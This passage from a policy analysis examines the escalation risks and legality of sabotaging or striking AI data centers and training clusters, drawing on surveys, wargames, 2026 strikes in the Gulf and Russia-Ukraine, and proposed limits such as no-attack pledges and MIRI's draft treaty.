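Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios and conclude that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Fearon's account also covers a state protecting its monopoly, because a leader whose rival is catching up is a declining power too.

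### When does acting pay?

A government deciding whether to sabotage a project has to weigh the danger it hopes to reduce against the danger it may create. Leaving law and morality aside, acting pays only if:

(fall in the chance of the feared outcome × its loss) > (cost of acting + chance of escalation × its loss)

Suppose sabotage would lower the chance of the feared outcome by 0.2, that this outcome and escalation would each mean a loss of 100, and that the operation itself would mean a loss of 2. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 100 = 20. If the chance of escalation is 0.1, the expected loss is 2 + 10 = 12, and the government should act. If the chance is 0.2, the expected loss is 2 + 20 = 22, and it shouldn't. The benefit and loss are equal when the chance of escalation is 0.18.

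Probably no intelligence agency could reliably tell a 10% chance of escalation from a 20% one, and the benefit of the sabotage is just as uncertain. If it lowered the chance of the feared outcome by only 10 percentage points, it would not be worth doing even if the chance of escalation were 10%.

The sum also leaves things out, most importantly the rival's own calculation. The rival chooses whether to escalate, so the chance of escalation isn't fixed. It will compare the likely consequences of retaliating with those of letting the attack pass. If it expects another attack in a few months, letting this one pass won't bring it peace, and retaliation starts to look better.

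The rival can also make this calculation in advance. If it knows that its enemy will sabotage any project that looks dangerous enough, it can hide the project, rush to finish it, or attack the enemy's clusters first. Each response changes the estimates that made sabotage look worthwhile. Delaney observes that Americans who prefer racing would want Washington to commit to severe retaliation against sabotage. China would then expect more harm from attacking, which might deter it. But if China attacked anyway, an American president who wanted to avoid escalating would have to break a public promise.

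Repeated operations also increase the risk of escalation. If each operation has an independent 10% chance of escalating, the chance that at least one of five escalates is 41%. A government estimating this risk may leave out people in other countries, who could suffer from the escalation despite having no say in the decision.

### What the surveys found

Researchers can't observe the chance of escalation directly, so they ask people how they would respond to hypothetical attacks. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider recruited almost 1,100 Americans through an online labor market and had each read about an attack on critical infrastructure. The nine scenarios varied the weapon and the consequences (Schneider 2018). Kreps and Schneider report in Good Authority that 42% of respondents were willing to retaliate with airstrikes when a cyberattack killed thousands of Americans, compared with 55%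 when a conventional attack did the same damage and 62% when a nuclear attack did.

So the weapon mattered even when the death toll was similar. This is evidence that remote sabotage is less provocative than bombing, but 42% support for airstrikes is still worrying. Kreps and Schneider also suggest that Americans may have been unable to imagine a cyberattack on the scale of September 11, because nothing like it had happened. If so, they might show less restraint once one did.

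Studies disagree about whether the severity of an attack affects public support for retaliation. Hedgecock and Sukin's later survey, *Responding to uncertainty* (2023), varied an attack's means, effects, timing and certainty of attribution. It found high support for retaliation whatever the attack's scale, and covertness affected support most. The experiment that Inkstick describes found that severity did affect support. Researchers therefore aren't close to estimating the risk of a particular operation.

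The West Point study is more useful because it separates how often people escalate from how far they go. Its 735 cadets read about a cyber or physical attack that killed or wounded four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attacker was the Iranian army, a group sponsored by Iran or a group with no named sponsor. Sukin and Hedgecock counted 40.7% of the responses to cyberattacks as escalation, compared with 5.0% of the responses to physical attacks.

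Part of that gap comes from the list of responses the cadets could choose from. A cadet could escalate from a cyberattack by choosing physical force, but had no higher option after a physical attack by Iran's own army. Sukin and Hedgecock therefore compared the answers with what random choices would have produced. For a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group, random choices would have led to escalation 43% of the time, and the cadets escalated 54% of the time. For a physical attack by the same group, the figures were 29% and 9%. The gap remains after this comparison, but it is smaller than in the headline figures.

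Cadets also chose milder retaliation after a cyberattack than after a physical attack. Their most common choice was a cyberattack on the insurgents, and they were less likely to want to bomb a state. But about a third still wanted to answer a cyberattack with physical force, so a saboteur takes a considerable risk in assuming that a conflict begun online will stay there.

### The case that cyber operations rarely escalate

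*Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), by Erica Borghard (now Erica Lonergan) and Shawn Lonergan, presents the best-known argument that cyberattacks rarely lead to escalation. It argues that a government wanting to retaliate with a cyberattack may have no suitable operation ready. Even if it has one, the effects are uncertain and often limited, and using it may mean losing a capability the government would rather save. Since cyberattacks usually do limited damage, their victims also seldom have reason to respond with military force.

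Lonergan wrote for the Atlantic Council that war games, statistical analysis, surveys and case studies had found little evidence that cyber operations cause escalation. One such project, reported in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), combined crisis games with a survey of 800 people. About 52% of the respondents chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred offensive cyber operations. Lonergan's *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* also argues that cyber operations can limit the risk of conflict as much as they increase it, because they give governments an option short of war.

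Whether a cyberattack on AI infrastructure escalates may depend on when governments use it. Healey and Jervis (2020) accept that cyber operations have relieved pressure between states during the relative peace since 1991, but argue that the risk of escalation can change quickly when relations between states change. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* adds that nobody has seen cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals, and finds no basis in the research for confidence that they would be safe. This is a strong objection to relying on the peacetime record, since a crisis over Taiwan is when an American or Chinese leader might most want to disable the other side's AI.

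In the largest cyber wargame, Schneider and colleagues had 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbor. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons. Others learned that the enemy had such a weapon against them. The remaining teams faced both conditions or neither.

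Fear of the enemy's cyber weapon mostly made players more careful. No team without a cyber weapon of its own used nuclear weapons. In the more intense of the two scenarios, 21% of the teams that had the cyber weapon and were not vulnerable to one used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of those that had it and were vulnerable. Many teams saw the cyber weapon as a chance to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces by other means while those forces were cut off. Players trusted it so much that, in the same scenario, over 30% of the teams without one included it in their plans anyway.

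The game was somewhat biased toward this result, because the researchers deliberately made the weapon more effective than a real one would probably be. The teams also had no live opponent, so nobody retaliated against them. Still, the result is a useful warning that a government able to switch off its rival's military AI for a few days might feel pressure to do much more before the systems came back.

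### Do the findings apply to frontier AI and physical strikes?

None of these experiments involved an attack on a frontier AI project. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advise on an AGI crisis, but these are meant to help the United States prepare, not to measure how often such a crisis would turn violent. Anyone who puts a number on the risk is therefore extrapolating from experiments about power plants and insurgents.

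The older findings probably apply best to a quiet remote operation, outside a crisis, that sets a developer back a few weeks. The damage is limited, the public may never hear about it, and governments have long tolerated intrusions. But such an operation is a poor warning. Schneider found no evidence in wargames that cyber operations are effective signals, partly because it is hard for the target to tell from the operation what the attacker meant.

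Schneider's 2019 escalation ladder puts cyber operations with only virtual effects alongside sanctions and diplomacy. It puts drone strikes and covert military strikes higher, in a range where nobody is sure what would start a war. A drone attack on a data center belongs in that range, even if it delays a project no longer than hacking would. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls destroying data centers a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, and notes that past sabotage has typically taken place during wars. The data center strikes of 2026 provide little evidence about whether such an attack would start a war, because they all took place in wars that had already begun.

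The record of restraint may also reflect the targets that governments chose. Sukin and Hedgecock note that states tend to use deniable operations over lower-stakes issues, where a massive response wouldn't be worthwhile. The stakes would be much higher if the target were a project that its government considered vital to national survival. If a rival's superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify risking a war to stop it, supporters of sabotage can't easily assume that the rival would be less willing to risk war to protect it.

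## The precedent for frontier AI, and rules proposed to limit attacks

An attack on AI infrastructure can make later attacks more likely, because other governments may cite it to excuse their own. On March 7, 2026, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused the United States of bombing a desalination plant on Qeshm Island and cutting off water to 30 villages. "The U.S. set this precedent, not Iran," he said. The United States and Israel both denied attacking the plant. Araghchi called the attack a crime rather than arguing that water plants had become lawful targets. He seems to have meant that Iran's enemies could no longer complain if Iran did something similar.

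A precedent can change what states are legally entitled to do, or only what they expect other states to do. Those expectations can matter as much as the law to someone deciding where to build a data center.

### How an attack can change the law

One strike can't create a customary right to attack data centers, but repeated strikes might if the attackers claimed a legal right and other governments accepted the claim.

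The precedent set by an attack depends heavily on the attacker's stated reason. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that a state which breaks a rule but appeals to an exception within it confirms the rule. If a government bombs a training cluster and says an army was using it, the government accepts that it needed a military reason, even if it is lying. It would be proposing a new rule if it instead said that any state may destroy a rival's bid for superintelligence.

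The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that states' failure to react to a practice over time can be evidence that they accept it as law, but only if they were able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Even if covert sabotage of AI projects became common, other governments' silence about it would be weak evidence that they accepted it as law, as with Stuxnet.

A rule also survives repeated violations as long as other governments keep calling them unlawful. In *From Ukraine to Iran, Attacks on Civilian Sites*, Lokker and Moyer describe a trend of increasingly brazen violations, including many attacks on infrastructure that doesn't meet the test for a military target. Governments may stop protesting if their protests have no effect, and lawyers could later cite their silence against the rule.

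### What governments condemned in 2026

The United Arab Emirates immediately summoned Iran's ambassador and protested that the attacks violated its sovereignty and international conventions, according to Iran Watch's *UAE Summons Iranian Ambassador and Delivers Note of Protest* (2026). On March 8, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in its *Statement by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026) that Iran had launched more than 1,400 missiles and drones at infrastructure and civilian sites, in violation of the UN Charter.

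On March 11 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2817 by 13 votes to none. Bahrain had drafted it on behalf of the Gulf states and Jordan. The Council found that Iran's attacks breached international law and deplored the targeting of civilian objects, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2817* (2026). Middle East Eye's *UN Security Council condemns Iran attacks on Gulf* (2026) reports that the resolution had 135 sponsors.

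These strong protests concerned the whole bombardment. The complaints about sovereignty and the Charter would have been the same if every drone had hit an air base. Only the complaint about civilian objects concerns Iran's choice of targets, and we can infer little from it about how the 135 sponsors would treat a data center that an army was using.

The resolution also didn't mention the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. China and Russia abstained for that reason, according to Agence France-Presse (2026), and the Council rejected a Russian draft that called on all sides to de-escalate. On the day of the vote, a missile hit Bank Sepah's data center in Tehran. Iran can say that the Council objects to such strikes only when Iran carries them out. That accusation would be unfair to many sponsors, who had plenty of other reasons to condemn the bombardment, but selective condemnation makes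 it harder to persuade Iran that a general rule exists.

Russia condemned Ukraine's strikes on Yandex. On October 12, the Russian news site Lenta.ru reported that Rodion Miroshnik, a Russian foreign ministry envoy, had said that Russian data centers were civilian infrastructure because they provided communications and services to ordinary people, and that the strikes could be considered terrorism. A day earlier, Russia's Defense Ministry had announced more strikes on Ukrainian data centers. Miroshnik's reasoning would protect many of those too, and Ukraine's lawyers could cite it. Lithuania's prime minister, by contrast, suggested more strikes on Russian data centers, but this was a political remark, not a legal claim.

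### Did anyone claim a right to attack AI sites?

No government involved seems to have claimed a right to attack AI infrastructure simply because it is used for AI. Iran came closest. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iranian state media called Amazon's data centers legitimate targets because the American military used AI systems hosted by Amazon, such as Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. That claim may have been false of those particular buildings, but it appeals to the existing rule about military use.

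About ten days after the first strikes, Iran's Tasnim news agency listed around 30 sites linked to companies such as Google, Nvidia and Oracle as "enemy technology infrastructure", and said that as the war widened, "the scope of Iran's legitimate targets expands". Most of the sites were apparently chosen for their role in AI development or cloud computing, according to SMEX. Tasnim's military reason was that the companies had supplied technology to Israel's armed forces. But lawyers must assess each target separately, as the Lieber Institute explains, so a company's sales to an army can't justify attacking all its offices. If more governments published lists like this one and defended them as lawful, they would set a much more dangerous precedent than the strikes did.

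Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that Kyiv called its strikes on Yandex a response to Russian attacks. Journalists often described them as strikes on AI. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reports five damaged sites, including a server farm belonging to the social network VKontakte. But a headline about the strikes' effects doesn't establish Ukraine's legal position.

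The strike on Sberbank's site may be the most relevant to frontier AI, because the data center was still under construction, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If no part of it was running, Ukraine could justify the attack only by how the Russian army was going to use it. A government that wanted to stop a rival from finishing a training cluster might cite this strike, but it would be a poor precedent in peacetime, because Ukraine was already fighting Russia and did not claim that an unfinished AI project was itself a threat.

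Abuwasel, a lawyer who practices in the Gulf, cites an older precedent. In 1898, during its war with Spain, the United States cut a British company's telegraph cables, and in 1923 an arbitral tribunal held that the United States didn't owe the company compensation. Abuwasel concludes that companies are very unlikely to recover their losses from the states that attacked in 2026, which may well be right in practice. But the British company's contracts required it to carry official Spanish messages, so the cables had a clear connection to the enemy government. The case would be much weaker support for Iran if no army was using Amazon's buildings.

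### Iran's threat to Stargate UAE

In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. The video included a map of the site's supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies are building the $30 billion computing cluster in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati firm G42. It has a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt and is the first phase of a 5-gigawatt AI campus.

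That caption is a boast, not a legal argument, but it had consequences. The UAE is revising its plans for the campus, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six anonymous sources. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile site. Officials were also considering air defenses, underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, including the military's. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. Reuters could not find out how close the new plan was to completion.

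Emirati officials had begun reviewing their plans soon after Iran's first attacks, so the video can't have been the only cause. They needed to know whether Iran would strike again, and a legal opinion that Iran had no right to do so wouldn't have helped much. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. Euronews' *Data centres are the new front line* (2026) reports that the British data center operator Pure DC paused its investments in the region after one of its sites was damaged, and that a UN adviser has urged Europe to also rethink where it builds data centers.

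Changes like these can affect how the law applies. If the UAE moves military data into a mountain, it will be easier to argue that the remaining sites are civilian. But an army's interceptors are military objectives, so placing interceptors beside a data center could put the civilians there in more danger, even while protecting them from drones. Stargate UAE is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. A missile aimed at the base could hit the cluster by mistake, although being near the base doesn't make the cluster a lawful target.

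Frontier developers elsewhere may respond in the same way. If they expect attacks on training clusters, they have reason to build underground, spread their work over more sites and keep locations secret. These measures would make sabotage harder, but they would also make it harder for foreign governments to see what a project was doing, or for inspectors to check that it was keeping to an agreement.

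### Would the countries with the most computing lose the most?

The reciprocity argument is that the United States should oppose a permissive rule because it has the most AI infrastructure to lose. This looks persuasive because, by the 2025 count, if such a rule led every country to lose 1% of its advanced AI clusters a year, the United States would lose nearly three times as many as all other countries combined.

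But countries wouldn't necessarily lose the same share of their computing. Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centers in less than a week (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). American companies have far more data centers, so an attacker would struggle to hit as large a share of them. Most American and Chinese data centers are also on home soil, which gives them some protection, according to the Modern War Institute. The United States has the most computing at stake, but it may therefore be among the countries best able to absorb an attack. Its sites abroad are more exposed, as Amazon's experience shows.

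A bigger problem with using reciprocity to win support for a rule is that countries would benefit from it unequally. A ban on attacking training clusters would help a country that is far ahead in AI keep its lead, while a country far behind might prefer a permissive rule because sabotage would set the leader back more. China has enough computing of its own to value protection, but its view could change if American companies pulled far ahead. Beijing would be more likely to accept a ban that came with some limit on the AI race or a share of the benefits.

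The usual objection to restraint is that it wouldn't bind an adversary. Iran attacked Amazon without waiting for a rule that allowed it. After those strikes, the British defense think tank RUSI predicted that others would probably follow Iran (*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*), and within months Russia and Ukraine were hitting each other's data centers. American restraint probably wouldn't have prevented any of these attacks.

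Still, a rule can be useful even if the worst offenders ignore it, because it gives other governments a reason to condemn an attack, help the victim and refuse to help the attacker. The United States would find it harder to gather 135 sponsors for a resolution about its own data centers if it had claimed a right to destroy other countries'. Under the rule, the United States could still repel an attack and strike military objectives in a war.

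The objection is stronger for covert sabotage in peacetime. If a rival can corrupt an American training run without being accused, the United States gets little in return for holding back. A promise not to sabotage AI projects would therefore need a way to investigate suspicious failures, which most of the proposed limits lack.

### The UN norm and the permanent cyber forum

The voluntary UN norm on critical infrastructure is the easiest limit for states to accept because it restricts them so little. It covers only cyber operations that their legal obligations already forbid, and it wouldn't have applied to any of the drone and missile strikes of 2026. It has no inspectors, and a victim has to work out for itself who was responsible.

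The norm could become more useful if governments agreed on what it protects. The European Union, Britain and the United States already treat data centers as critical or essential infrastructure, according to RUSI. Other governments could do the same and say that the norm covers hosted models that hospitals or emergency services depend on. A training cluster is harder to include, because an unfinished model provides no service to the public.

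UNIDIR suggests discussing the protection of shared infrastructure and data in the Global Mechanism, the UN's new permanent cyber forum. Because the forum is permanent, governments can return to the subject as the technology changes. But it works by consensus, so a single state that doesn't want to limit its options can block an agreement. The forum is more likely to produce a common list of protected services than a ban on sabotaging frontier AI.

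### A digital Red Cross emblem

Armies recognize a field hospital by the red cross or red crescent on its roof. The International Committee of the Red Cross has been developing a digital equivalent to identify the computer systems of medical services and humanitarian organizations. The marker would show that the law already protects a system, but would not create new protection. This would help an attacker who wants to comply but can't tell a hospital's server from other servers.

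The emblem relies on rules that states have already accepted, so it should attract fairly wide support. Digital signatures could help show that a recognized authority had issued the emblem, but they couldn't prove that nobody was running targeting software behind it. Hospitals also have reason to worry that criminals would use the emblem to find them.

For AI, the emblem would probably work best where a hospital runs its own diagnostic model. If the hospital rents a general-purpose model that also serves thousands of other customers, marking the whole system would extend medical protection to people who have no right to it. The emblem would also be less useful against a missile, because a strike on a building can't leave one server inside it unharmed. A frontier developer couldn't use the emblem to protect a training cluster.

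### Separating military and civilian computing

SMEX argues that data centers should not be lawful targets and calls for a "clear firewall" between military and civilian uses. It wants governments to require this separation by regulation and operators to adopt it as policy. Defenders already have a flexible duty to take feasible precautions, which the proposal would make firmer.

Armies that rely on commercial clouds would resist a strict ban on sharing sites with civilian users, because separate buildings cost money and would make military targets easier for an enemy to identify. A government that cares about its civilians should accept these drawbacks, but it may be tempted to keep sharing sites because an enemy may hesitate to attack a site that civilians also use.

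Compliance would be difficult to check. RUSI points out that the large cloud companies don't publish lists of their clients or say where work is running, and that they can move it between sites almost seamlessly. A building used only for civilian work one day might be used to plan air strikes the next. Companies could restrict military customers to named buildings and let independent auditors confirm it, but in wartime an enemy might not believe auditors who worked for the other side's contractor. The voluntary guidelines that UNIDIR and the UN human rights office are developing for companies that supply military AI would be a natural place to introduce these measures.

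Separating military from civilian systems works better for hosting than for frontier training. A company can run one copy of a model for the public and another on a military base, but both copies come from the same training cluster. If the army is due to receive the next model, an enemy can at least argue that the cluster has a military purpose, even if no soldier ever uses the cluster.

### A no-attack pledge like India and Pakistan's

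In December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities or help anyone else attack them. The agreement took effect in 1991. The two governments have exchanged lists of the facilities it covers every January 1 since 1992, despite later fighting, including in 2025.

The agreement shows that enemies can keep a narrow promise with little trust in each other. It doesn't provide for inspections, and it survived even though each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list.

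The United States and China could make a similar pledge not to attack each other's largest training clusters, either physically or by remote sabotage. The pledge could be binding, unlike the UN norm, and it would apply in peacetime, when most of the law of armed conflict does not. Listing the sites would probably reveal little, because a gigawatt data center is hard to hide from satellites. A pledge between these two countries alone would cover most of the world's frontier projects.

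A similar agreement covering AI would be harder to keep than the nuclear agreement between India and Pakistan. Everyone would notice if India bombed a Pakistani reactor, but sabotage of a training run could be mistaken for an innocent failure. The governments involved would need a hotline and perhaps a joint technical team to examine suspicious failures, which would require developers to reveal more than they would like. India and Pakistan also both fear radiation drifting across the border, a danger that an attacker would not face from damaging a training cluster.

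Neither government is likely to promise never to attack a cluster that is running the other's weapons in a war. The pledge could exclude such clusters or apply only in peacetime. Supporters of MAIM would object to the pledge itself, because it could protect a reckless project until it was too late to stop, which is a good reason to combine it with limits on dangerous training. But if the main danger is a war that starts from a mistaken or hasty attack, even a simple peacetime pledge would be valuable, and it looks like the most promising of the proposed limits on attacks for frontier AI.

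### Special protection, as for dams and nuclear plants

Additional Protocol I gives special protection to nuclear power stations, dams and dikes, even when they are military objectives. A nuclear station loses this protection only if it supplies power in "regular, significant and direct support" of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

A data center doesn't hold back floodwater or contain radioactive material, so the reason for the rule doesn't easily apply to it. An attack could still kill people by disabling the system that dispatches ambulances, but a power plant or a waterworks is the better comparison. SMEX's director, Mohamad Najem, compares data centers to the electric grid and sewage systems. That comparison supports less protection than SMEX wants, because an army may lawfully attack an ordinary power plant that meets the test for a military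 objective.

A new treaty could adopt only the rule's strict exception. An army could then attack a data center that provided essential civilian services only if the center gave regular, significant and direct support to military operations and attacking it was the only way to end that support. This would protect such centers much better than the present test of an effective contribution. The dispute over backups would also matter less, because attacking one of five identical copies would rarely end the support.

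The countries most likely to fight over data centers may not accept special protection for them. Iran, Israel and the United States haven't joined even the existing protocol, and an army that depends on commercial clouds would be asking its enemy to spare them while doubting that the enemy would comply. Outsiders would also struggle to find out what a data center was running, and the protocol's sign for protected works, three bright orange circles in a row, wouldn't tell them. Special protection doesn't always work, either. The protocol covers dams, but an explosion destroyed Ukraine's Kakhovka dam in 2023 while Russian forces controlled it, although Russia denied responsibility.

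### A treaty that authorizes attacks

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence could kill everyone, drafted a treaty in 2025 under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of superintelligence. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, perhaps a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. They would also move large groups of AI chips into monitored facilities and restrict dangerous research.

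The draft would let a member take "protective actions" against anyone building superintelligence or about to, including a state that had never joined. These could range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The actions would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, normally taken after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The other members would promise not to retaliate for a proper protective action or treat it as a provocation.

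The draft offers a better basis for attacking a training cluster than one government's private judgment. Members would have agreed in advance on a numerical limit, and monitored chips would give them better evidence than satellite pictures. If the United States and China had both stopped, neither could easily accuse the other of using sabotage to win the race. The draft also gives a violator a clear way to avoid an attack, which MAIM often fails to do.

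The weakest point of MIRI's proposed treaty is that a single member could act on "credible evidence", so a government with a grudge might attack a cloud business and call it enforcement. The members could require a vote, or at least a finding by the treaty's inspectors, before anyone used force. MIRI might reasonably worry that the delay would let a dangerous project finish first. But a false alarm could at worst lead to nuclear war, so a vote seems worth the delay in all but the most urgent cases.

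MIRI concedes that there isn't yet the political will for such an agreement. Better algorithms may also make the limit obsolete by letting developers do more with less computing power. A treaty would have to lower the limit over time, and smaller clusters are harder to find.

### Would consent or the Security Council make the attack lawful?

MIRI's draft treaty invokes self-defense under Article 51, but a treaty can't turn a training run into an armed attack by declaring it a threat to everyone. Consent is a better justification for acting against members, because a state that joined would have agreed to the inspections and to the consequences of cheating. The African Union's founding treaty is a partial precedent because it lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. However, the Union's assembly has to make that decision, while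 MIRI would leave it to individual members.

How long such consent lasts is also uncertain. If China joined the treaty, and a later Chinese government denied cheating and ordered foreign forces to stay away, many lawyers would say it had withdrawn its consent to their use of force. Breaking the treaty would still be wrongful, but other members couldn't use force as a countermeasure.

Consent given in a treaty can't justify an attack on a state that never joined, because treaties bind only their parties. However many governments join, they would still need a valid claim of self-defense or authority from the Security Council to bomb a country outside the group.

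The Security Council can authorize force against nonmembers as well as members, and MIRI's proposed treaty might make such authorization more realistic. If all five permanent members had stopped their own projects, they would have much less reason to shield another country's. But if China or the United States broke the agreement, it could veto any resolution against itself. The Council would therefore be most useful against a smaller country, although the most dangerous violator would probably be China or the United States.

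An attacker with the Council's authority would still be bound by the law of armed conflict. A civilian laboratory doesn't become a military objective because its training run is illegal. If its model has no actual or intended military use, an army that started hostilities by bombing the cluster would be attacking a civilian object. Some lawyers think the Council can override certain treaty rules, but few would say it can authorize attacks on civilian objects. The Council could instead order the host government to close the site and, if the government refused, authorize troops to seize the building and switch off the machines. That would be far more dangerous for the troops than launching a missile, but it could stop the project without destroying the laboratory.
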